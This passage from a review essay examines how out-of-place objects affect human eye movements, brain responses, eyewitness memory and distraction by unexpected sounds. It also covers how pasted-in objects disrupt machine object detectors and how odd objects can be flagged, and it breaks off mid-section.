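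The number of trials may partly explain the difference. Each of Võ and Henderson's students saw only ten unfitting objects and ten fitting ones, and the average times to reach them had standard errors of about a third of a second. The study could easily have missed a quarter-second head start for the unfitting objects. Coco and colleagues showed each person about 70 scenes of each kind. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a weak attraction that begins after a few fixations. The immediate attraction reported in 1978 has much less support.

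It is also unclear why an odd object would attract the eye. One theory is that viewers look at whatever is most informative. Pedziwiatr and colleagues asked people to rate how "informative or recognizable" small patches of each picture were, with the whole scene shown alongside. Raters gave slightly lower scores to patches with unfitting objects, such as a flip-flop on a bathroom sink. This counts against the theory, unless raters gave lower scores because those objects were hard to recognise.

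### When people are looking for something else

People preparing for a memory test have good reason to study an out-of-place object, such as a printer on a stove. In *Stuck on semantics* (2017), Tim Cornelissen and Melissa Võ used a task that gave people no such reason. They asked people to find a letter T laid over photographs of indoor scenes, which they could do without recognising any object. Some of the scenes contained an object that did not belong, such as a toothbrush in an office. People still spent more total time looking at these objects than at fitting ones in the same positions. Cornelissen and Võ concluded that people process the relation between an object and its scene whether or not they need to.

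People can look longer at the toothbrush without taking measurably longer to find the letter. Search time depends on all the fixations before the letter is found, so a slightly longer one on a single object can have too small an effect to detect.

In a conference abstract, *Language experience may modulate attentional disengagement to scene grammar inconsistencies during free-viewing*, Vingron and Vo (2024) looked for distraction in a more ordinary kind of search. When people viewed scenes freely for five seconds, objects that did not belong drew and held their gaze. Another 24 people had to decide whether a named object was present. They showed no sign of distraction by semantic or syntactic violations when the named object was present, but the violations still had a weaker effect when it was absent.

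The two experiments' results may differ because a named object comes with clues about where to look. Someone searching for a pan can go straight to the stove, while a letter T could be anywhere, so the searcher's eyes will pass over many irrelevant things. On this account, an odd object slows people more when the search is long or has little to guide it. The results for absent objects fit this account, since people have to keep looking until they give up.

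*Disentangling the effects of spatial inconsistency of targets and distractors when searching* (Spotorno, Malcolm and Tatler, 2015) studied misplaced objects that people were not searching for. In one scene, a vacuum cleaner hung on the wall and a painting sat on the floor, and people had to find the vacuum cleaner. Their first saccade went toward the painting no more often than chance. When they looked at the floor, where a vacuum cleaner would normally be, their eyes tended to land first on the painting only if it was larger than the ordinary objects there. Once their eyes landed on the painting, they stayed on it longer than on the ordinary objects.

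People took longer to reach the target in these rearranged scenes, 787 ms after the first saccade compared with 544 ms in normal ones. The target was in the wrong place too, so the delay doesn't show that other out-of-place objects slowed the search. The experiment would have needed scenes with the painting on the floor and the vacuum cleaner in its usual place to show how much of the delay, if any, was due to the painting.

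### What the brain registers, and when

Researchers usually measure brain responses to out-of-place objects by showing many pictures and averaging the scalp voltage recorded after each picture or object appears. Out-of-place objects produce a more negative voltage than fitting ones over the front and centre of the head, starting about 200 to 250 ms after they appear. Researchers call the early part of this difference, at roughly 250 to 350 ms, the N300, and the later part, up to about 600 ms, the N400. The N400 is best known from studies of reading, where it follows a word that makes no sense in its sentence.

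Many researchers link the N300 to difficulty recognising an object and the N400 to the work of fitting it into the scene afterwards. This distinction is shaky because, as Coco and colleagues note, the two responses have heavily overlapping or even indistinguishable distributions on the scalp. An N300 is therefore weak evidence that someone saw the hydrant less well, and it is not evidence about the mug.

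A third response, the P600, is a positive shift that begins about 600 ms after a word that breaks the rules of grammar. Võ and Wolfe's 2013 experiment tested whether brain responses to scenes show a similar distinction between meaning and grammar. Objects that did not belong in the scene produced an N300 and N400, while objects that belonged but were in an unusual place produced a late positive response resembling the P600. A beer bottle hovering in mid-air produced an N300 but no P600, so the brain does not seem to treat floating as a more extreme form of misplacement.

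These results give some support to Võ's distinction between misplaced objects and objects that do not belong in the scene, both of which Biederman classed as semantic. The comparison with grammar is weaker, because different processes can produce similar responses on the scalp.

The brain can register a mismatch even without a full scene. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* reports N300 and N400 responses to mismatched objects even when the background was only a texture. In the N300 period, responses to unfitting and fitting objects differed about half as much on textures as on real scenes, and did not differ on plain-colour backgrounds. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* also reports a weaker response when objects clashed with a background material than when they clashed with a whole scene.

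In most brain recordings of this kind, people keep their eyes still, and the object is large or close to where they are looking. Coco and colleagues instead recorded brain activity while people looked around freely. The eyes move on after about a quarter of a second, but the brain's response to each fixation lasts much longer, so the responses overlap. The researchers used a regression model to estimate how much each fixation contributed to the combined signal.

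The researchers found an N400-like response to out-of-place objects that seemed to begin before people looked directly at them. The response became clear about 370 ms after the start of the preceding fixation, when people had typically been looking at the object for only about 130 ms. Such a response normally takes at least 200 ms to appear. The response was also more widespread and lasted longer when timed from the preceding fixation than from the fixation on the object. The researchers concluded that people had begun to process the object's meaning during the preceding fixation.

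The model could not fully separate the responses to the two fixations. Estimating both at once made the results too noisy to show an effect for either. Still, the early response fits the eye movements, since people must pick up something about an odd object from a distance to look at it sooner.

### How long and how far the effect reaches

Coco and colleagues also compared brain responses to other parts of the scene, such as a towel, between rooms that contained a flashlight and rooms that contained toothpaste. This was their most precise comparison, with roughly 900 fixations per person for each kind of room. Responses differed by less than 0.1 microvolts, compared with about 0.4 to 0.5 microvolts when people looked at the out-of-place object itself. The margin of error rules out a difference much larger than 0.25 microvolts. For small objects, this agrees with Biederman's finding that an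 out-of-place object doesn't make the other objects in a scene harder to see.

The flashlight could still have had a brief after-effect that is not visible in the average. People made about 13 ordinary fixations per scene, many of them before they looked at the flashlight, so a disturbance to only the next one or two would be hard to detect.

Lu and Henderson (2024), in *Encounters with semantic violations do not interfere with immediately subsequent scene-viewing behavior*, tracked the eyes of 102 people viewing the 62 SCEGRAM scenes. They analysed the first three fixations after each person looked away from the critical object, which cover about a second of viewing. People had looked longer at the out-of-place objects, as usual, but neither their next fixations nor the jumps between them were significantly longer or shorter. People also didn't turn toward parts of the scene related in meaning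 to the odd object, as they might have if they were still thinking about it. Lu and Henderson concluded that the disruption did not extend beyond the object's borders.

The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how small a disturbance the study could have detected. Its conclusion also covers only where and how long people looked. Someone might look at the mug for the usual 300 ms but take in less of it because they are still puzzling over the hydrant.

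Coco and colleagues gave their viewers a memory task. After each scene disappeared, they waited 900 ms, showed it again and asked whether anything had changed. Accuracy was almost the same for scenes with unfitting objects (85.3%) and fitting ones (84.6%). But only the flashlight or toothpaste ever changed, so these scores do not measure how well anyone remembered the towel.

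## Tests of memory and distraction in people

Researchers who study eyewitnesses put an odd object in someone's hand and then ask people what that person's face and clothes looked like. Other psychologists play people an odd sound and time how long they take to make an unrelated decision.

### Eyewitnesses and weapons

Witnesses tend to describe a culprit less accurately if the culprit was holding a weapon. Psychologists call this the weapon focus effect. In 1987 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a man and a restaurant cashier, with the man holding either a gun or a check. According to *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect*, people who saw the gun looked at it more than others looked at the check. They also made more mistakes describing the man and picked him out of a line-up less often.

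Loftus's group considered two explanations for why a weapon impairs a witness's memory. A weapon is frightening, and fear may narrow the witness's attention to the source of danger. A gun in a restaurant is also out of place, like the octopus in the farmyard, and may hold attention for that reason alone. If the second explanation is right, a harmless but sufficiently odd object should impair memory just as much.

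In two experiments published in 1998 as *Unusualness and threat as possible causes of "weapon focus"*, Kerri Pickel showed students videotapes set in businesses, in which a man was either empty-handed or held one of several objects that differed in how threatening and how unusual they were. How accurately the students described him depended on how unusual the object was, not on how threatening it was. Their choices from a photo line-up were equally accurate in every condition. Many of those who saw him with the harmless, ordinary object could not name it, and in the second experiment many said he had held nothing, so they had evidently paid it little attention.

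*Is a knife the same as a plunger?* (2024) reports that a whole raw chicken, one of Pickel's unusual objects, impaired memory about as much as a weapon does. The paper also describes her later work. In 1999 she found that a gun did not impair memory at a shooting range or when a police officer held it. That fits the unusualness account, but a gun is also less frightening in those settings. In 2009 she found that a knitting needle impaired memory more than a knife when a man held the object, and less when a woman did. This result is harder to attribute to fear, because few people would find a knitting needle more frightening than a knife.

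### How large the effect is, and what threat adds

*Of guns and geese* (Fawcett, Russell and colleagues, 2013) pooled the studies up to that point and found that witnesses who saw a weapon scored lower than witnesses who did not, with an average effect of *g* = 0.53. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It means that a randomly chosen witness who saw no weapon would outscore a randomly chosen witness who saw one about 65% of the time, against 50% if weapons had no effect. The effect varied with how long witnesses saw the scene, how long they waited before the test and how much threat was involved, but not with whether the event took place in a laboratory, a simulation or real life.

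Both this meta-analysis and a second one, by Kocab and Sporer in 2016, found that harmless unusual objects impair memory about as much as weapons. They also found signs that threat matters. In the first, the effect was larger when the culprit used the weapon threateningly, and in the second, it was larger when the event was a crime. Kocab and Sporer had expected guns to impair memory the most, but knives and other weapons impaired it more. They suggested that knives might look more frightening.

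A few experiments have separated the effects of threat and unusualness. Kim and colleagues (2014) varied the two independently and found that each impaired memory. Two other groups found larger effects for weapons than for harmless odd objects, but this comparison isolates the effect of threat only if the objects are equally odd. Experimenters also cannot ethically frighten people very much. In one recent experiment, viewers who had just watched a robbery at knifepoint rated their own arousal at 1.7 out of 5. These laboratory experiments show that oddness alone can impair memory, but they provide little evidence about how terror affects a victim's memory.

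### Recent failures to find it

Newer experiments have had trouble reproducing weapon focus. In *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"*, Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023) adapted material from an American study that had found large effects. Viewers remembered a robber equally well whether he held a gun or a cell phone.

The same group then made a new video for *Is a knife the same as a plunger?*, choosing conditions that earlier studies had linked to large effects. In the video, a woman holding a knife, a plunger or a water bottle robs a man. She is in view for about 12 seconds. The researchers showed it to 162 people in a laboratory and to 228 others online, half of them without sound. They scored each person's description of the robber by the share of its details that were correct.

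| Object in her hand | Laboratory, with sound | Online, with sound | Online, without sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 76.7% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Knife | 77.7% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Plunger | 77.6% | 75.3% | 76.3% |

Only the online group with sound showed the effect. In that group, the knife lowered scores by about 4 points and the plunger by 5, which is close to the average effect in the 2013 meta-analysis. The researchers could not explain why the laboratory group, which watched the same video with sound, showed no effect. Chance may be part of the reason, because with 38 people per object, the margin of error for the knife's effect runs from almost zero to more than 7 points.

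The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that an object harms memory by not fitting the event. People expect a robber to have a knife, and online viewers who watched with sound rated it only 3.8 out of 10 for how unusual it was in that situation, compared with 8.7 for the water bottle and 9.8 for the plunger. If that idea were right, the bottle should have harmed memory more than the knife, yet memory was best with the bottle. Ratings of how unusual each object was in general fit the results better, at 2.0 for the bottle, 4.1 for the knife and 6.2 for the plunger. Viewers gave these ratings after a questionnaire that called the event a robbery, so they may have judged the objects differently while watching. Still, the theory needs a more exact definition of "unusual".

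Fawcett, Peace and Greve (2016), in *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, judged weapon focus robust enough to guide legal practice, provided that courts consider what the witness expected to see. Several of these failures came later. The average effect across many studies is probably real but modest, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will appear.

### Unexpected sounds

Sound is useful for testing whether an anomaly can interfere with an unrelated judgment, because an unusual sound cannot hide a visual target or draw the eyes away from it. Parmentier, Leiva and colleagues (2022) used a typical version of this test in *Distraction by violation of sensory predictions*. Participants saw a digit from 1 to 6 on a screen and pressed one key if it was odd and another if it was even. They had been told to ignore any sound they heard. Just before the digit appeared, they heard the same tone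 on 80% of trials, a burst of white noise on 10%, and nothing on the other 10%.

Like the toaster in the kitchen example, the ordinary tone is irrelevant but expected. Comparing the noise with silence would be misleading, because any sound warns people that a digit is coming and helps them get ready. People responded more slowly when silence replaced the tone.

Unexpected sounds slow people's responses slightly. Leiva, Andrés and Parmentier (2021), in *Aging Increases Cross-Modal Distraction by Unexpected Sounds*, combined four studies with 204 people and estimated that unexpected sounds lengthened response times by 2.9% in young adults and 6.5% in older ones, or about 15 ms and 33 ms for a decision that takes half a second. Accuracy hardly changed.

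People react more to the broken expectation than to the rarity of the sound. In a 2011 experiment by Parmentier and three colleagues, the common and rare sounds followed a predictable pattern, and even the common sound captured attention when it broke that pattern. *Expectations Modulate the Magnitude of Attentional Capture by Auditory Events* gives the simpler example of a voice reading out "1234568". The 8 captures attention, although it would not in its proper place. When people can predict the odd sound, the delay shrinks or disappears. Pickel's finding about the gun at the shooting range is similar.

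Odd sounds can also speed people up. In the digit experiment, half of the trials showed no digit and required no response. If people had responded on the previous trial, the noise slowed their next response by roughly 20 ms, estimated from the published test statistics. If they had not, it sped up their next response by about the same amount. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the noise had almost no effect on average.

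García-López and Parmentier (2026), in *Distraction by deviant sounds*, found a similar split among 115 people who pressed keys to report where a dot had appeared. An unexpected tone slowed them when the right key was the one they had just pressed and sped them up when it was a different one. The slowing was the same with two keys as with four, but the speeding up was stronger with two. The researchers suggest that a surprise both suppresses the action a person has just performed and makes a new one easier to start.

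### Memory for scenes with an odd object

Findings differ on how well people remember out-of-place objects. Friedman and others found that people remember them better than fitting objects, Draschkow and Võ found the reverse, and Cornelissen and Võ found no difference. Fewer studies have measured memory for the rest of the scene.

*Disrupted object-scene semantics boost scene recall but diminish object recall in drawings*, by Bainbridge, Kwok and Baker, measured how well people remembered scenes and the objects in them. Thirty people studied twelve photographs for ten seconds each. Every photograph contained an added object, which fit the scene in half of them, such as a microscope in a laboratory, and was out of place in the rest, such as a beach ball in the laboratory. After six minutes of a digit-memory task, people drew every scene they could remember. Online workers who did not know the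 purpose of the study then judged which objects each drawing included.

People remembered more of the odd scenes, drawing an average of 5.0 out of 6, compared with 4.2 of the ordinary ones. But they remembered fewer of the other objects in the odd scenes, drawing 19.8% of them, compared with 23.4% in the ordinary scenes. The added object appeared in 65% of the drawings of odd scenes and 54% of the drawings of ordinary scenes, not a significant difference.

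Drawings of odd scenes may have included fewer bystanders on average because the odd objects helped people recall more scenes, rather than because they made people forget the bystanders. The beach ball, for example, may have reminded people of a laboratory they would otherwise have forgotten, and they would have remembered little else to draw in it. Thirteen drawings of odd scenes showed only the added object, compared with five of ordinary scenes. If forgotten scenes count as zero, the averages also imply that people drew about 16% of all the bystanders they had studied in each condition. By that measure, the odd objects didn't reduce the total number of bystanders people drew, but spread them over more drawings.

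There is also no sign that an out-of-place object impairs memory for the rest of the scene over a shorter interval. In *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes*, Gong, Xuan and colleagues (2017) showed nineteen students two small pictures for 1.5 seconds, such as a car on a road or a car on a river. A second later the students saw the pictures again and had to say whether one had changed. They noticed 79% of changes to the object and 56% of changes to the background. They noticed slightly more background changes when the object in the original picture was out of place, though the difference fell just short of significance. Each picture contained only one object, so the experiment tested memory for the background and not for other objects like the mug.

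### Limited attention and misread settings

Most of these researchers explain the costs in terms of limited attention. People can fully process only a few things at once. An odd item takes up some of that capacity, and less remains for everything else. The long looks that odd objects receive are one visible form of this. ("Attention" in this sense is not the same thing as the operation of that name inside a language model, where irrelevant text can interfere by other routes.)

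A hydrant in a kitchen can affect how a viewer judges a mug in two ways. It may make the viewer doubt that the room is a kitchen, which changes what they expect to find, so they may judge the mug differently even if they examine it as carefully as ever. It may also draw attention away from the mug, so that the viewer takes in less of it even if they are quite sure that the room is a kitchen.

Distraction can be distinguished from reasonable inference by whether the anomaly is relevant to the judgment. A burst of noise carries no information about whether a digit is odd or even, and a plunger carries none about the colour of a robber's belt, so any harm they do to those judgments cannot come from reasonable inference. *Attentional Capture by Deviant Sounds* reports that unusual sounds disrupt tasks regardless of the mental processes involved, which is what a general drain on attention would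 produce.

If an out-of-place object makes someone misremember a laboratory as a beach, they should add other beach objects when they draw the scene from memory. Bainbridge and colleagues counted 21 invented objects in 149 drawings of odd scenes and 25 in 126 drawings of ordinary ones, so the odd objects did not lead people to invent more. This is some evidence that odd objects don't make people misread the setting, although people saw each scene for ten seconds, which is plenty of time to be sure what the setting is.

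The attention account's weak point is that attention is hard to observe. In the laboratory robbery, the knife, plunger and bottle each received only 11–12% of viewing time, with no significant differences. Viewers looked at the robber less when she held the plunger, yet remembered her just as well. Bainbridge's viewers looked at odd objects for about half a second longer and at all the other objects combined for about half a second less, though the second difference was not quite significant. They had looked at the added objects they later drew for about 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.9 for those they forgot, and this link was not clearly stronger or weaker for odd objects than for fitting ones. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the other objects, so it is not known whether people forgot those because they had looked at them less. A shortage of attention cannot fully explain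 the effects of odd sounds, because it should slow every response, and odd sounds made some responses faster.

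## Pasting objects into photographs to test object detectors

Researchers can test an object detector on the same living room photograph a thousand times, with an elephant in a different place each time, without fatigue or memory of earlier trials affecting the results. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) did this in *The Elephant in the Room* and found that the elephant could make a detector miss a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. Their study raised the question of how an out-of-place object affects a machine's detection of other objects. Its figures describe detectors from 2018 and are now out of date, but researchers still have not settled how much of the effect comes from the elephant being out of place and how much comes from pasting in anything at all.

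### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues took their photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds. They ran a detector on an unaltered photograph and recorded each box it drew, along with the box's label and confidence score. Then they cut an object out of another photograph along its outline and pasted it into the first, without softening the edges. They moved the object across the picture in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand altered versions of a typical photograph. They compared the detector's output for each version with its output for the original.

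At many positions in the living room, the detector did not report the elephant, although nothing covered it. At one position, it labelled the elephant a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not overlap. At some positions the detector stopped reporting the cup and the book, and at another it relabelled a chair as a couch. Biederman's viewers had not shown this kind of spread when a sofa floated above a hydrant.

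The living-room example used one of the strongest detectors of the time, and the researchers admitted that it might look contrived. For further examples, they chose the photographs and the pasted object at random and ran five detectors. A keyboard pasted into a picture of hot dogs led the strongest detector to label one hot dog a teddy bear. In a side experiment with Google's text reader, moving a keyboard to a different spot, still far from a sign, changed the reading of the sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

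The researchers did not design the objects to do harm, unlike attackers who make patches that hide distant objects. But they ranked the altered pictures by how many new kinds of object the detector reported and took the published examples from that ranking, so only the averages show how common the effect is.

### How often the output changed

To calculate those averages, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 photographs and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. For each position they paired the boxes in the altered picture with boxes of the same label in the original. The overlap of a pair is 1 if the boxes coincide and 0 if they do not touch. The score for the whole picture is

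S = (sum of the overlaps) / max(boxes in the altered picture − 1, boxes in the original).

The "− 1" allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the original output has boxes for a couch, a cup and a book. With the elephant in the room, the detector reports the elephant, the couch and the cup, but not the book. The couch's new box overlaps its old one by 0.98, and the cup's by 0.95. The altered picture has three boxes, or two without the elephant, and the original has three, so the sum is divided by three:

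S = (0.98 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.64.

The researchers counted a position as "affected" if the score fell below a threshold. This position counts as affected at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

| Positions included | Affected at 0.5 | at 0.7 | at 0.95 | at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| No object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered at all | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

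The top row includes objects that the pasted object hid, so the bottom row is the relevant one for bystanders. Even there, the strictest threshold counts changes that hardly matter. Shifting a box 100 pixels wide by a single pixel gives an overlap of 0.98, which counts as affected at the 0.99 threshold. The 0.5 threshold can miss large changes, since a picture with ten objects could lose four of them and still not count as affected. The table therefore shows that large disruptions were uncommon when the pasted object covered nothing, but it does not give the share of bystanders that the detectors lost.

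Some of the drop from 20.6% to 4.5% may be due to distance rather than covering, because positions where the elephant covers nothing are usually farther from the other objects. The subtraction in the formula can also hide errors. If the detector misses the elephant and reports a kite that isn't there, the "− 1" cancels the kite and the score stays near 1.

### Causes that have nothing to do with meaning

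Most of the causes that Rosenfeld's team proposed don't depend on the pasted object being out of place. A pasted object can hide part of another object, which makes the visible part harder to identify. It also has abrupt edges of a kind that is rare in training photographs. And detectors can be sensitive to tiny shifts in an image, because the way they summarise neighbouring pixels depends on exactly where each pixel falls.

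Zlotnikov and colleagues tested the role of edges by comparing five degrees of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing and brightness matching. The number of missed objects varied with the blending, but the pattern across backgrounds was the same at every degree. Rough edges therefore do not fully explain why detectors miss a pasted object, though the test did not cover effects on the other objects in the photograph.

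Another proposed cause is a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, then keep the box with the highest confidence score and delete the ones that overlap it. Suppose a detector has deleted a chair's box because it overlapped a higher-scoring box for a couch. If the elephant hides part of the couch and the couch's box disappears, the chair's box survives. The detector may then delete another box that overlaps the chair's, for an object that the elephant never touched. In this way a change can spread across the picture, even though each step involves only neighbouring boxes.

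A chain like this usually starts with a partly hidden object, so it does not easily explain changes at positions where the elephant covered nothing. Something else would first have to alter the detector's confidence in one of the boxes. Detectors that don't use the clean-up step can also fail. Zlotnikov's team tested one such model, YOLO26M, and it missed 159% more objects on new backgrounds than in the original photographs.

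### Features from outside the object

Rosenfeld and colleagues thought the main cause was probably "feature interference". A detector identifies an object from features it computes over a rectangle, which also contains some of the object's surroundings. Each feature draws on a wider area of the picture, so the features also include information from outside the rectangle.

They demonstrated this with a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The noise had no meaning, so at least some interference does not depend on whether an object fits its surroundings. This single picture shows that interference can happen, but it does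 not show that interference explains the missing cup.

*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) ran a broader test, hiding either the objects in COCO photographs or their surroundings, and compared three detector designs. R-CNN cuts the object out of the photograph before the network processes it. Faster R-CNN processes the whole photograph and then cuts out the object's features. YOLOv3 processes the whole photograph without cutting anything out.

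Hiding the surroundings did not affect R-CNN's performance, but Faster R-CNN's performance on bottles fell by 61%. When the whole object was blacked out instead, R-CNN performed at chance, while YOLOv3 labelled objects 4.7% better than when only the object was visible. YOLOv3 could still label a traffic light that was completely hidden. But on fire hydrants, the performance of both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 fell by more than 70% when the hydrant was hidden, so they were relying mostly on the hydrant itself.

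Cropping the picture first therefore prevents the surroundings from affecting an object's label, but it also removes useful context and requires some other way of finding the object.

In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert separated interference from learned expectations. They trained small networks of the same three designs to tell pullovers from shirts. Each image had a garment in one corner, and the other three corners were black or contained other items, such as bags and sandals.

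| Items in the other corners | Cropped before processing | Features cropped | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Chosen at random | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Always the same for each garment | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| The same in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

Random neighbours, which carried no information about the garment, lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Swapped neighbours lowered it almost to zero, because during training the neighbours alone had been enough to give the right answer. Real photographs are never that regular, so the last row is an extreme case. Still, the experiment shows two ways that an elephant could affect how a detector identifies a cup. It could add irrelevant features to the detector's description of the cup, as any object might, or, because it is out of place, it could bring in learned associations that make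 the detector less likely to recognise the cup.

### Adding objects that fit

Rosenfeld's team took four randomly chosen photographs and copied an object in each to another place in the same photograph. The copies also caused errors, even though the objects already belonged in the picture, which counts against oddness as the sole cause. The foot of a copied cow was labeled a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a partly hidden plant was labeled a handbag or a cup. But hidden parts played a role in some of these errors, and the researchers did not report how often copies changed the boxes of untouched objects.

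Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, came closer to a proper test of whether an added object affects detection of the objects already in the picture. They added objects of a kind already present, such as another car in a street full of cars, and scaled them to match. The new object never overlapped an existing one. They left it out of the scoring and counted any other difference from the original output as an error. The test covered 500 COCO photographs and eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

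Between 10.5% and 15.6% of the altered images caused an error, depending on the detector. In one traffic scene, the detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after Wang and Su inserted another vehicle. All the errors they checked by hand were missed objects or detections of objects that weren't there, never wrong labels or badly placed boxes.

These rates are somewhat inflated because, whenever an insertion caused an error, Wang and Su's program tried moving the object closer to the centre of the other objects and added to the total only the new positions that also caused errors. Without these additions, the counts imply errors in 28,959 of 282,820 images, or about 10%. An image also counted as an error if even one of its boxes changed. The detectors found between about 3 and 15 objects per photograph on average, so the share of original objects affected could be much smaller.

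Most of the insertions were close to existing objects, which also raised the error rate. In a pilot test with 50 photographs, a bird placed next to an existing object caused errors in 17.0% of images, compared with 9.8% when it was placed at random. This fits the idea that neighbouring features interfere with each other.

Wang and Su added only objects that fit the scene, and the elephant study added only objects that did not. Their error rates are not comparable because the two studies defined an error differently. Together they show that adding an object can change what a detector reports about the other objects in a photograph, even when the added object fits the scene. Neither study shows how much being out of place adds to this effect.

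### Newer detectors

No one appears to have repeated the elephant test on the transformer-based and open-vocabulary detectors of 2025 and 2026 and scored only the objects already in the photograph. An open-vocabulary detector finds whatever a user describes in words, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Several studies have run similar tests.

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared COCO photographs that showed an object with typical objects, such as a toaster with a microwave, to photographs that showed it with unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. On the photographs with unusual combinations, the transformer-based detector Co-DINO scored 5.4 to 9.5 points lower, depending on the version, and the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO scored 6.3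 points lower.

These photographs may also differ in other ways, such as clutter and object size, so the researchers also generated 5,523 artificial scenes. They varied how many companions an object had and whether those companions were typical. When objects were alone and only the background varied, a version of Co-DINO with standard training scored 90.8 on typical scenes and 87.9 on unusual ones. With four companions, it scored 85.5 and 77.3. The gap grew from about 3 points to 8, which suggests that the companions mattered. But every object in the unusual scenes was out of keeping with the others, so the test didn't measure how an out-of-place object affects the detection of ordinary objects around it.

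Gairola and colleagues also found that pasting extra objects into the training pictures reduced Co-DINO's average gap on the artificial scenes from 6.3 points to 3.9 or 1.7, depending on the pasting method. Favouring unlikely combinations reduced it further, to 2.1 or 1.0. The gap on real photographs barely changed, from 9.2 points to between 8.5 and 9.0. Some of the extra improvement on artificial scenes may come from familiarity, since the final stage of training included other scenes from the same image generator.

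Zlotnikov's team tested five detectors, three of them transformer-based, but scored either the altered object alone or all the objects together. Their results still hint at an effect on the untouched objects. In one test, they moved an object within its photograph, without letting it overlap anything, and filled in the gap it left. YOLO26M missed the moved objects no more often than before, but its misses across whole pictures rose by 2.5%, so the extra misses must have been among the untouched objects. In another test, they enlarged an object. Faster R-CNN then missed the enlarged objects 7% less often, but its misses overall rose by 2.7%. Both increases are smaller than the roughly 5% margin of error given by the team's conservative formula, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, the effect on untouched objects is small. Moving or enlarging an object also doesn't necessarily make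 it look out of place.

The same team examined why detectors miss a transplanted object. A detector might propose a box and then discard it because its confidence is too low, or it might never propose one. On the backgrounds that suited an object least, the share of objects with any adequate box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%. When detectors did propose a box, the average confidence of those boxes fell by only 3.3%. Most of the misses therefore occurred because the detector never proposed an adequate box, and lowering the confidence threshold would not recover those objects.

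Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to paint strange objects into street photographs. They scored the detectors only on the painted objects. An object's location affected detection more than what the object was, and the same scenes tended to produce misses whatever object they contained. Detection also depended on the wording of the request. Grounding DINO missed 16% of the painted objects when asked for an "object" and 54% when asked for "something on the street".

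Two other papers from 2025 briefly mention what happens to the other objects in an image when one is changed. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, removing one seal from a picture of the ice sometimes raised a detector's confidence in another seal. A seal on the ice is not out of place, so this effect, too, does not depend on oddness. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* shows a driving scene in which replacing one object with a realistic substitute left the boxes around the others almost unchanged. These individual examples do not show how often either result occurs.

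### Detectors that flag the odd object

The system could also detect an out-of-place object and warn that the rest of its output may be unreliable. In a 2025 review of more than 240 papers on context in object detection, Jamali and colleagues still list out-of-context objects among the field's challenges.

Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, built a system to detect out-of-place objects. It labels each object twice, once from the pixels in its box alone and once with the help of the other objects' labels, sizes and positions. It flags the object if the two results differ by more than a chosen amount. The results should agree for a couch in a living room, but for an elephant there, the pixels suggest an elephant while the surroundings suggest something else.

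The researchers tested the system on 106,036 COCO pictures to which they had added an object that did not belong or was two to five times its usual size. They measured how often the system rated a randomly chosen odd object as odder than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The system scored 0.980 when given the correct boxes and labels, 0.897 with correct boxes but predicted labels, and 0.771 when it had to find and label the objects itself. On computer-generated indoor scenes, it scored only 0.709 even with the correct boxes and labels.

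The 0.980 may also depend partly on the pasting. For comparison, Acharya and colleagues treated low confidence in a label as a sign that the object was odd. That rule scored 0.043, so the odd objects nearly always had the more confident labels, and the opposite rule would have scored 0.957. A pasted object lies on top of everything else and is often complete, so it may be unusually easy to label. An out-of-place object that was really in the scene, and partly hidden by furniture, could be much harder to flag.

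## Tests of people and models on altered scenes

The pasted elephant made a detector miss other objects, and Biederman's floating sofa did not have this effect on people, but the two experiments used different pictures and tasks. Giving people and models the same altered scenes allows a fairer comparison. Several groups have done this, and others have used the human research to build tests for vision-language models. Nearly all of these studies asked about the odd object itself, not about other objects in the scene, such as the mug in the kitchen. A few asked about something else, such as the setting, and these give more direct evidence of whether an odd object affects other judgments.

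### People and neural networks on the same pictures

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten online experiments with 80 people in each. A box marked a spot on the screen, a photograph appeared, usually for 200 ms, and people typed one word for the object that had been in the box. In one experiment, the researchers cut out the object and pasted it at the same spot in another photograph. That photograph had originally shown either the same kind of object, so the background suited it, or a different kind.

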